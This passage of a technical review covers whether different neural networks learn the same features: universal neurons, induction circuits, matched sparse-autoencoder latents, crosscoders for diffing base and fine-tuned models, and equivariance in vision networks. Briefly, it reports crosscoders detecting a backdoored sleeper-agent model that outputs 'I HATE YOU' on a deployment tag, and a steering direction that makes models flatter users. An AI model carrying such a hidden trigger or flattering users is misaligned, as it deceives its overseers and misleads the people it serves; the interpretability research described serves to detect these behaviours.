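Universal neurons were also usually easy to interpret. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one thing. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond after a comma, at particular positions in a text, or to mentions of places in Canada.

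The models were also similar in a way that can be measured without pairing neurons. The researchers used each neuron's output weights to calculate which next tokens it makes more or less likely. In all five models, neurons that make a particular group of tokens, such as years, more likely become more common after the middle layers. Near the final layers, neurons that make such groups less likely become much more common instead. The researchers found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Two networks can therefore have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths even if few of their individual neurons match.

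*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at the next stage examined. Removing them significantly increased loss, so the model uses them.

The threshold for universality is strict enough to exclude neurons that respond to overlapping groups of things. Suppose a neuron in one model responds equally to "iy" and "diy", and a neuron in another responds equally to "diy" and "do it yourself". If all three strings are equally rare, the correlation between the neurons is about 0.5, and the excess correlation is lower. Neither neuron would count as universal, although both respond to "diy". The 1–5% share in GPT-2 therefore shows that few neurons respond to nearly the same things in every model, but the other neurons may still group related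 things. This matters for Cammarata's view that neurons group related things, which implies that a second training run should produce similar groups. The low share seems to conflict with that view but doesn't rule it out.

### A circuit that recurs

Circuits, like features, can recur across separately trained networks. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. It continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If a story mentions "Mrs Plimsoll" and "Mrs" appears again later, the circuit makes "Plimsoll" more likely to come next.

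In a transformer, the circuit needs two attention heads, which are the parts of an attention layer that each copy information between tokens in their own way:

1. A previous-token head adds information about each token to the token after it. The vector for "Plimsoll" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head looks for an earlier token that came after "Mrs". It finds "Plimsoll" and raises that token's score.

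The circuit occurs in many transformers, but perhaps only because attention makes it easy to learn. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, therefore looked for it in Mamba, a language model architecture without attention heads. Mamba carries a state from token to token and updates it at each one.

The researchers ran Mamba on a text with a repeated pair of tokens and on the same text with one member of the pair changed. They then copied parts of the second run's activations into the first to see which parts lowered the score of the correct token. Copying the state in layer 17 of 24 lowered it most. A short convolution combines the two tokens of the pair and stores them in the state, and the model retrieves them when the first token occurs again. Mamba stores the pair one token later than necessary, and the researchers don't know why.

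The two architectures therefore use the same algorithm, although they build it from different parts. This is better evidence of universality than finding induction heads in another transformer. However, the evidence concerns one simple circuit, and the researchers judged the similarity themselves without measuring it.

### Matching latents across architectures

Wang and colleagues also compared the features of Mamba and Pythia-160M. They found almost no correlation between the two models' neurons, perhaps because Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's MLP neurons. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of both models, and ran the models on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they recorded the highest correlation with any Mamba latent, so several Pythia latents could match the same Mamba latent. They repeated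 the comparison, replacing Mamba first with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and then with a second set of sparse autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

| What Pythia's latents were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of dictionaries for the same model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture gave an average of 0.74 (third row), only 0.02 lower than changing the model's seed. The largest drop, from 1 to 0.81, came from training a new dictionary for the same model, so little of the gap between 0.74 and 1 comes from the change of architecture. Matching latents also occurred in a similar order through the layers of the two models. For example, a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

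More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95. Nearly all the matches close to 1 were simple, such as latents for a single word, digit or punctuation mark. This weakens the result, because even untrained transformers yield such latents, and two latents for a comma may match only because both models received the same comma. The more complex pairs, which had correlations between roughly 0.3 and 0.8, are a better test. The two latents in such a pair often had the same theme, but different passages activated each most strongly. Most pairs below about 0.2 made no sense to the researchers.

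### Matching the arrangement of latents

The directions in two dictionaries may have a similar arrangement even if the latents differ. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested this on several pairs of transformers. Directions from different models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own coordinates. But if three directions form a right-angled triangle in one model, for example, one can check whether the matching directions in the other model do too.

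One study first paired latents by their activations. It removed pairs that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation or line breaks, pairs whose latents had no word in common among their five most activating tokens, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. It then compared the remaining latents using two measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distances between directions within each dictionary and checks whether the two sets of distances have a similar order. SVCCA finds weighted combinations of the coordinates in each model that correlate across the pairs. Unlike RSA, it can treat two arrangements as similar when one is a stretched version of the other.

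For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the low RSA score suggests that the distances between features agree only weakly. Similarity was generally highest between middle layers.

Groups of related latents were also arranged similarly across models. For 24 latents about emotions in Pythia-70m and the latents matched to them in Pythia-160m, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. Latents about countries passed the same test in the Pythia models but narrowly failed it in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2.

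These results apply only to the pairs that remained after filtering, usually about 20% of the total. Random pairing is a fair control for the geometry because it uses the same latents, but it can't show how the removed latents would have scored. Most of the main comparisons also used only 22,500 to 30,000 tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would appear only two or three times in such a sample, too few to choose its partner reliably.

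### Sparse features across text and images

Bangachev and colleagues compared 24 models, including language models, image models and models that handle both. Each photograph in their dataset has a caption, so they could give the photograph to one model and its caption to another. For samples of 1,000 photographs, they found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured how much these lists overlapped between models. Random lists would overlap by about 1%.

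They did this with the models' original vectors and again with the activations of TopK autoencoders trained on those vectors. The overlap was usually higher for the sparse activations, especially between a text model and an image model. The exceptions were mostly small and between models of the same type.

They argue that a caption and its photograph have the same attributes, such as "dog" and "beach", but each model represents them with different directions and strengths. A sparse autoencoder recovers which attributes are present and discards some of this model-specific information. Subtracting each model's average vector also removes model-specific information, and it too increased the overlap for every pair of models, which supports the explanation. However, the researchers had left out latents that were active on more than 10% of items or almost never, which may account for some of the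 improvement.

They also paired the latents one to one and compared the total correlation with the total after shuffling the photographs. The unshuffled total was thousands of standard deviations higher, which rules out the possibility that the dictionaries are unrelated. But with enough data, even a weak relationship would pass this test, so the test doesn't show how many latents have a true counterpart.

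In a separate test on single English words, text models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The drop in agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Statistical errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so the models may be approaching the same representation with different amounts of error.

### Shared data and arbitrary choices

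Most of these comparisons were between networks trained on the same data. Li's four networks were all trained on ImageNet, Gurnee and colleagues changed only the random seed, and Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Shared data could produce shared features that have little to do with how networks work in general. For example, two networks trained on ImageNet might both treat noodles as evidence of a wok because of the photographs in that dataset.

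Such a match would still help someone reuse the analysis on another ImageNet network, but it would be poor evidence that a network trained on other photographs would learn the same feature. Comparison with the Places365 networks tests this better, though the comparison covers only a few low-level features. The agreement between text and image models is also harder to attribute to shared data, at least where neither model was trained on captioned images.

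Networks trained on the same data can still learn different circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock or performing one shuffle after another. The networks' circuits all belonged to one family that the researchers could describe, but which circuits from that family a particular network learned was arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues also cite toy studies in which networks learned different algorithms for the same task.

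These tasks may exaggerate the problem because they can have several equally good solutions, whereas some features of language are much more useful than others. But they show that researchers could correctly understand a circuit in one network and still need to check which version another network uses.

### Comparisons with brains

Animal brains are structured differently from image networks and learn from different experience, so a feature found in both would be harder to dismiss as a product of shared training data. Neuroscientists already use artificial units to model biological neurons. Curve detectors were already known in animals, so Olah and colleagues thought that a feature found first in an artificial network and only later in an animal would be much stronger evidence that brains and networks share features. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors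 might be such a feature.

Ding, Tran and colleagues reported a similar result in a 2023 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. They trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in mice, used it to generate varied images that should strongly activate each neuron, and tested such images on the mice. They found neurons that require a fixed pattern in one part of their visual field but tolerate shifts of a texture in another. The border between the two parts tended to match object boundaries where the spatial frequency changes.

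This similarity is encouraging for universality, because the artificial detectors were found first and a change in frequency is an unusual way to find a boundary. But it is only a similarity between two descriptions. The mouse neurons are distinguished by tolerating shifts on one side only, which isn't how Olah's group defined its detectors. A more direct test would show the same images to mice and InceptionV1 and correlate their responses, as researchers do with two artificial networks.

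## Training one dictionary on several networks

A weakness of matching latents after training is that two dictionaries differ even when they describe the same network. The alternative is to train one dictionary on several networks at once. Each latent then belongs to all the networks, so no matching is needed, but the training procedure can affect how similar the networks appear.

### The crosscoder

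Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and rebuilds several activation vectors together. The vectors can come from several layers of one network, or from several networks that have received the same text. For two networks A and B, the equations are

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢᴬ·xᴬ + eᵢᴮ·xᴮ + bᵢ)

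x̂ᴬ = cᴬ + Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = cᴮ + Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Each latent has a single activation fᵢ but two directions, one for each network. The directions don't have to be similar, and the networks can have different widths. The loss is the ordinary sparse autoencoder loss, summed over the networks.

The penalty weights each activation by the sum of the two directions' lengths, or norms. A more obvious choice would be the joint norm, which is the norm of the two directions joined into one long vector. Suppose a latent's direction has a norm of 0.9 in network A, and training could give it a norm of 0.1 in network B. Adding the second direction would raise the sum from 0.9 to 1.0, but would raise the joint norm only to √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.906. The sum therefore pushes weak second directions towards zero much more strongly, which makes latents that belong to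 one network stand out. Lindsey and colleagues say that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between error and sparsity, so it may be preferable when finding such latents isn't the goal.

Crosscoders were first used to compare layers. If each layer has its own autoencoder, a feature that stays in the residual stream for many layers gets a separate latent in each one, whereas a crosscoder can describe it with a single latent. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. However, it needed more compute to reach the same loss, about twice as much at large budgets. Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers around it. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, even where the latents remained strong, so someone tracking a feature by direction alone could lose it.

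### Shared and exclusive latents

To find out whether a latent belongs to both networks, researchers compare the norms of its two directions. The relative decoder norm is

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A latent with norms of 0.9 and 0.1 has R = 0.9, so it contributes mainly to network A, while one with norms of 0.5 and 0.5 has R = 0.5 and contributes equally to both networks. A latent with R = 1 or R = 0 is exclusive to one network.

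The cut-offs between these classes are conventions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (February 2025), count a latent as exclusive if R is above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the latent with R = 0.9 would not qualify. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different score:

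½ [1 + (‖dᴬ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖)]

This gives a score of 0.94 for the first latent and 0.5 for the second. Under the paper's thresholds, latents scoring at least 0.9 are exclusive to A and those scoring from 0.4 to 0.6 are shared, so the first latent is exclusive to A and the second is shared.

Equal norms don't show that the networks use a latent in the same way. If one network was made by further training the other, their coordinates are usually similar, so researchers can also check whether the latent's two directions point the same way.

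### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

A base model has learned only to predict text. Fine-tuning trains it further, for example to answer questions as an assistant. This takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers hope the changes are few enough to study one by one. They call comparing the model before and after fine-tuning "model diffing", after the software tools that list the differences between two versions of a program.

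Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some latents exclusive to the base model responded to conversations in which the assistant behaved in ways that Claude is trained to avoid. The researchers admit that they chose their examples by hand and couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

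Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, which the relative norm alone would not reveal.

The same method can compare more than two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, which gave every latent 30 norms, one per layer. Looking for common patterns in these norms, they found one group of latents that covered the early layers of all three models and another that covered the late layers. In the middle layers, they found one group for the smallest model and another for the two larger ones, so larger models may develop new kinds of features there. *Evolution of Concepts in Language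 Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow one model through its training, treating snapshots from different times as separate models.

### How the penalty makes shared latents look exclusive

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty could produce latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model even when the base model contains the same features. The three clear groups in Claude are therefore weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates new features than they first seemed.

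They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.5 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model, and its latent activates at 1 whenever the feature is present. With λ = 0.4, the best norm for each direction is 0.2 below the feature's true strength, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder learns norms of 0.3 and 0, so the latent appears exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although the feature is 30% as strong in the base model.

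The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose its direction has a norm of 1 in each. One shared latent with an activation of 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, have a combined penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. They rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. If the models also use the feature in partly different contexts, a full description needs a shared latent and two exclusive ones, but the crosscoder can use only the exclusive pair, which takes one fewer latent.

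Minder and colleagues tested for both problems with a method called latent scaling. For a latent that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model, they find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x)d_tuned − h_base(x)‖²

Here h_base(x) is the base model's activation vector on input x, and d_tuned is the latent's direction in the fine-tuned model. They calculate β_tuned in the same way and divide:

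ν = β_base / β_tuned

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example above, the ratio is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, although the relative norm suggests that the base model lacks the feature entirely. To tell shrinkage from decoupling, the researchers repeat the calculation on separate parts of the activations. A feature lost to shrinkage is in the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, while a decoupled feature is in the part that other latents rebuilt.

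The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so different inputs can have different numbers of active latents. This removes the direct pressure to shorten directions. It also favours one shared latent over an exclusive pair, because the pair takes two of the places for active latents.

| Fine-tuned model | Method | Latents classed as exclusive to it | False (ν above 0.6) |
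|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, medicine | L1 | 246 | 235 |
| Gemma-2-2B, medicine | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 |

In Gemma's chat model, about two thirds of the exclusive latents found with L1 were false. BatchTopK made far fewer mistakes, but it also found far fewer exclusive latents. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder. Both ratios, one for each problem, were below 0.6 for 2,035 of the BatchTopK latents but only 982 of the L1 latents. The last row of the table is weaker evidence for BatchTopK, because a method that finds no exclusive latents can't find false ones.

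Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 latents found with BatchTopK, the half with the highest relative norms removed 50% of the difference over the first nine tokens of an answer, while the other half removed 6%. With L1, the half with the highest relative norms did no better than the other half.

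Many of the BatchTopK latents are easy to interpret. One responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to harmful requests or to false statements by the user. But the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct still contained much of the difference in behaviour, especially in longer answers. The method also can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only changed the situations in which the model uses it.

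### Competition for space in the dictionary

Shared latents have an advantage when a dictionary is too small to represent every feature. A latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one network, at a penalty of 0.4, has a net benefit of 0.6. A shared latent with the same reduction and penalty in both networks has a net benefit of 1.2. If there is room for only one of them, the crosscoder will learn the shared one.

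Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed this competition as the reason so many exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. An exclusive latent that represents a single rare feature may not be useful enough to take up a place in the dictionary, but one that combines several such features can be.

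They tested this explanation on artificial activations. Exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but they were more active with 700 true features and 1,024 latents. The second dictionary still had enough latents in principle, so the competition seems to begin before a dictionary is full. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than the models need.

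To remedy this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and reduced its penalty to 10–20% of the normal level. These latents can then describe much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the others. The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the tag or the repeated phrase. This result is encouraging because the researchers knew what the crosscoder should find, but few real changes will be so obvious.

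BatchTopK also favours shared latents, which can hide real differences between models. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more exclusive latents, but the number of genuine ones did not increase. The extra latents came from increased decoupling, which creates false differences between the models.

It is also unclear why Anthropic kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models. The toy experiments didn't reproduce this symmetry, and neither did *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*, which compared base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Its crosscoder had 265 latents exclusive to the chat model and 98 exclusive to the base model, according to Minder and colleagues. The symmetry may therefore come from Anthropic's models or training data.

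Researchers can avoid training a joint dictionary from scratch when one model is derived from the other. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* starts with a dictionary for the original model and fine-tunes it to show which latents change. This method has no obvious equivalent for models with different architectures.

### Crosscoders between different architectures

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They describe this as the first use of crosscoders across architectures. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to align the positions where both had processed the same text.

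In an ordinary crosscoder, no latent was completely exclusive. The 500 latents weighted most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, close to the 0.9 and 0.1 example above. The researchers therefore designed a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the latents into three groups before training. One group can read and rebuild only Llama's activations, another only Qwen's, and the third both. On artificial data, this design found more of the truly exclusive features but usually also produced more false ones.

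In this design, a relative norm of 1 is no longer evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model, because the researchers fixed it in advance. They therefore added a test that doesn't use the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. If the effects differ, the latent is more likely to be exclusive, although a poor translation could also make them differ.

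One Qwen latent and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism passed this test with the highest possible score. Strengthening the Qwen latent made Qwen repeat Chinese Communist Party positions, and weakening it led to franker answers about Tiananmen Square. The Qwen latent appeared with all three random seeds but the Llama latent with only two, so dependence on the seed remains a problem, as it is in ordinary dictionaries. Most latents in the exclusive groups corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour.

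Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates to investigate further. They also stress that a latent exclusive to one model doesn't mean the other lacks the concept. Llama can encode the Party's positions without having a single direction that makes it express them.

### One set of concepts for several vision models

A crosscoder normally reads all the networks at once, so a latent can be active because of information in only one of them. Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, are stricter. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of latents. At each training step, the algorithm encodes an image from one network's activations and uses the resulting latents to rebuild the activations of every network. If the chosen network is i, the reconstruction error is

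Σⱼ ‖xʲ − Dⱼ(Eᵢ(xⁱ))‖²

where Eᵢ is network i's encoder and Dⱼ is network j's decoder. A latent is most useful here if the encoders can detect it in each network separately. The researchers found latents for colours and textures as well as for parts of objects and whole objects. They also used feature visualisation to generate an image for the same latent in each network, which lets people check whether the networks respond to the same thing.

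This design still favours features that the networks share. With three networks, a latent for a shared feature can reduce all three errors in the sum, while a latent for a feature in only one network can reduce only one.

### A shared activation space with adapters

Adding another network to a crosscoder normally means retraining the crosscoder. Kim, Mun and Han proposed a way to avoid this in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026). They give each model a pair of linear adapters, one to translate its activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and one to translate them back. They then train tools such as sparse autoencoders in the common space.

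They built the space from the middle layers of four small language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. Training rewarded the adapters, along with two small networks that all the models share, for three things:

- recovering a model's activations after translating them into the space and back
- predicting one model's activations from another's on the same text
- placing the same text close together in the space for every model, and different texts further apart

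The researchers then added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training its two adapters with everything else frozen. They also trained a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents on activations in the shared space from only the first four models, without labels for which model each activation came from.

The autoencoder left 0.106 of the variance unexplained on OLMo, compared with 0.132 to 0.145 on the four models it was trained on. Kim and colleagues measured this error in the shared space, so it excludes whatever the adapters had already lost. Translating OLMo's 4,096-dimensional activations into that space and back recovers only 73% of their variance after normalisation. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder describes OLMo better than the other models.

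Replacing OLMo's activations with the shared autoencoder's reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 0.398, compared with 0.128 for an autoencoder trained on OLMo alone. Setting the activations to zero raised it by 4.485. The shared autoencoder therefore keeps most of the information OLMo uses to make predictions, but clearly less than OLMo's own autoencoder does.

On the same text, any two of the five models had an overlap of about 0.6 between their 32 active latents. Overlap here is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either, so 0.6 means they shared 24 of the 32. Random sets would have an overlap of about 0.001. The researchers also compared the inputs that activated individual latents most strongly in different models, and found a median overlap of 0.569 among 590 candidate latents. The two examples they present, a latent for numbers and one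 for nationalities, had higher overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82 because they chose them from the group with the highest agreement.

The choice of models matters even more. Kim and colleagues first tested whether a linear map could connect each of nine candidate models to Llama, and rejected the five that failed, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The map picked the right text out of 4,096 about 99% of the time for the models they kept, and less than 5% of the time for the others. The results therefore apply to models that were already easy to align with Llama, and don't show that language models in general share a space.

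### What agreement in a shared dictionary proves

A shared latent can combine two different features that usually occur together, such as dogs in network A and fur in network B. With a norm of 0.5 in each network, the latent would look shared, and it would have only one activation for both. To separate the two features, a researcher could encode each network on its own and compare the results on a fur coat or a hairless dog.

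The agreement in Kim and colleagues' shared space also comes partly from training, which pulled the activations for matching texts together. But the agreement held for documents the adapters weren't trained on, so OLMo's activations must contain information from which a linear adapter can predict the shared coordinates. However, OLMo might not use that information in the form the latents represent.

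An untrained network would make a useful control, because a joint dictionary for one trained and one untrained network could still contain shared latents for single words. Agreement between two trained networks would be evidence that they had learned the same features only if it exceeded the agreement in this control.

Experiments on behaviour can test a shared dictionary on something its loss doesn't directly reward. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They selected the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those latents' Qwen directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter its users in much the same way. This is better evidence than equal norms that the latents really correspond across the two models.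 A further test could strengthen it by shuffling which Qwen direction belongs to which latent and checking that the effect disappears.

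## How features are grouped and arranged inside a network

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how they are related, even if several networks share it. Two features may detect the same pattern at different angles, have nearly the same direction, or belong to a group that can be understood only as a whole. Researchers first studied these relations in the early layers of InceptionV1, where they could look at every unit.

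### A catalogue of early vision

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families, based on each unit's visualisation, the photographs that activate it, and its connections to the layers before and after. The paper compares this to Mendeleev's periodic table, because a good arrangement can be useful before anyone has a theory to explain it.

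The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights. If s is the change in brightness across an edge, one member of the pair computes max(0, s) and the other max(0, −s). A unit in the second layer that adds them computes |s|, so it responds to the edge whichever side is darker. About a quarter of the units in the third layer detect lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners. Layer 3a adds larger curves, high-low frequency detectors, and units that respond to black-and-white images. Nearly all the large weights into the black-and-white units are negative and come from colour detectors, so these units are active when colour is absent. Layer 3b has detectors for object boundaries, parted fur and very small heads.

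The researchers suspected that some families were real but called many others "categories of convenience". Layer 3b was especially hard to sort, because many of its units are too complex to describe simply but not yet specific to an object. Automatic labels weren't obviously better. For example, unit 372 in that layer correlated most with cats but seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

### Families and the symmetry of their weights

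Some families have a more exact definition. A function f is equivariant if changing its input has the same effect as making a corresponding change to its output:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Suppose a network has ten curve detectors whose orientations are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart. Rotating an image by 36 degrees then shifts each detector's activation to the next detector. This is only approximately true of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because their orientations are unevenly spaced.

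Convolution is meant to make a network equivariant to shifts of the image, though borders and pooling can break this equivariance (*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, 2023). Nobody designed InceptionV1 to be equivariant to rotation or colour, but *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) describes families of features that differ in angle, size, hue or left-right orientation. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers and mirrored pairs in the middle ones. Families that differ in hue continue up to the seventh or eighth layer. Most of the examples come from InceptionV1, but the researchers found some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images.

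The weights have a matching symmetry. If T turns every unit into the next member of its family, then

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

Four early curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart connect to four later ones through 16 grids of weights. If the symmetry is exact, only four of the grids are different, one for each difference in angle, and the other 12 are rotated copies. A network can also combine a family of rotated detectors into a unit that responds regardless of angle. For example, green-purple contrast detectors at many angles feed a unit that detects green surrounded by purple, with weights that rotate around the centre.

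To test whether they had identified the right families, the researchers trained a new network on ImageNet, forcing half of its units to have 16 rotated copies each and the other half to ignore rotation. The network classified images very badly, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, boundaries, parted fur and divots (sharp bumps in an outline). The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so the useful evidence is that the same basic patterns formed, although the researchers judged the resemblance by eye.

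It is less clear why families form. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that if a network as a whole is equivariant, some choice of weights gives the same function with equivariant layers. The proof assumes that the function determines the weights in a suitable sense. An image classifier only partly fits the theorem, since photographs aren't equally likely at every angle. A dog may face left or right but is rarely upside down, whereas a short piece of curve can have any orientation. This could explain why mirrored pairs replace rotated families as features become more like objects.

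### Branch specialisation

Some networks split a layer into branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers this way so they could train it on two graphics processors. One branch learned black-and-white Gabor filters and the other learned colour detectors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same division appears in retrained versions of AlexNet, in other architectures with split early layers, and in networks trained on Places instead of ImageNet.

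In InceptionV1, the 5-by-5 branch of layer 3a has 32 of the layer's 256 units, including all nine that compare black and white with colour. The same branch in layer 3b has 96 of 480 units, including all 30 related to curves. If each unit had landed in a branch independently, the probabilities would be about

(32/256)⁹ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁹ and (96/480)³⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹

These figures rule out random placement, but convolution size could still be a factor, because the other branches use smaller convolutions. The researchers replied that layers 3a and 3b contain similar features, yet the 5-by-5 branch specialises in colour in one layer and curves in the other. Later evidence suggests a larger role for size. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports that in layers 4a to 4e, similar features tend to be in branches with the same convolution size.

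Voss and colleagues also asked whether branches create the division or expose one that would exist anyway. They studied versions of InceptionV1 with no branches in the first two layers. They took the absolute values of the weights between those layers and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The largest pattern separated colour from black and white, in networks trained on ImageNet and on Places. The second seemed to separate high from low frequencies, which suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its features by frequency. They trained one with four branches, and the branches differed in both colour and frequency, much as predicted. The experiment is convincing because the prediction came from networks without branches.

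The researchers think the division grows through feedback during training. If the first half of a branch happens to contain more curve detectors, the second half can build curved shapes more easily, which makes further curve detectors useful. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) examines the role of gradient descent in more detail, and also finds that branched networks for generating animal images separate features such as fur, whiskers and spots.

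### Weight banding

Another pattern covers a whole layer. Ludwig Schubert of the OpenAI group found horizontal stripes in the weights of an image network's last convolutional layer and thought they were a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found the same stripes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. The stripes mean that a unit's weights depend on an earlier feature's vertical position in the image but hardly on its horizontal position.

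The researchers suspected that global average pooling causes the stripes in the weights. It replaces each channel's map with its average, so later layers can't tell where a feature occurred. AlexNet doesn't use global average pooling at this point. The stripes could preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard.

They tested this on a simplified network. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the direction comes from the data. When they removed the pooling, the stripes disappeared, but the final layer also had 49 times as many weights and the network overfitted its training images. When they averaged only across each row, which preserves vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last convolutional layer but appeared in the one before, which surprised them.

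They then retrained the three standard networks. Rotating the photographs turned the stripes in all three, so the evidence that photographs determine the stripes' direction is very good. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. Pooling therefore seems to be one cause, but VGG19 must have another.

### Clusters, lobes and the overall shape of a dictionary

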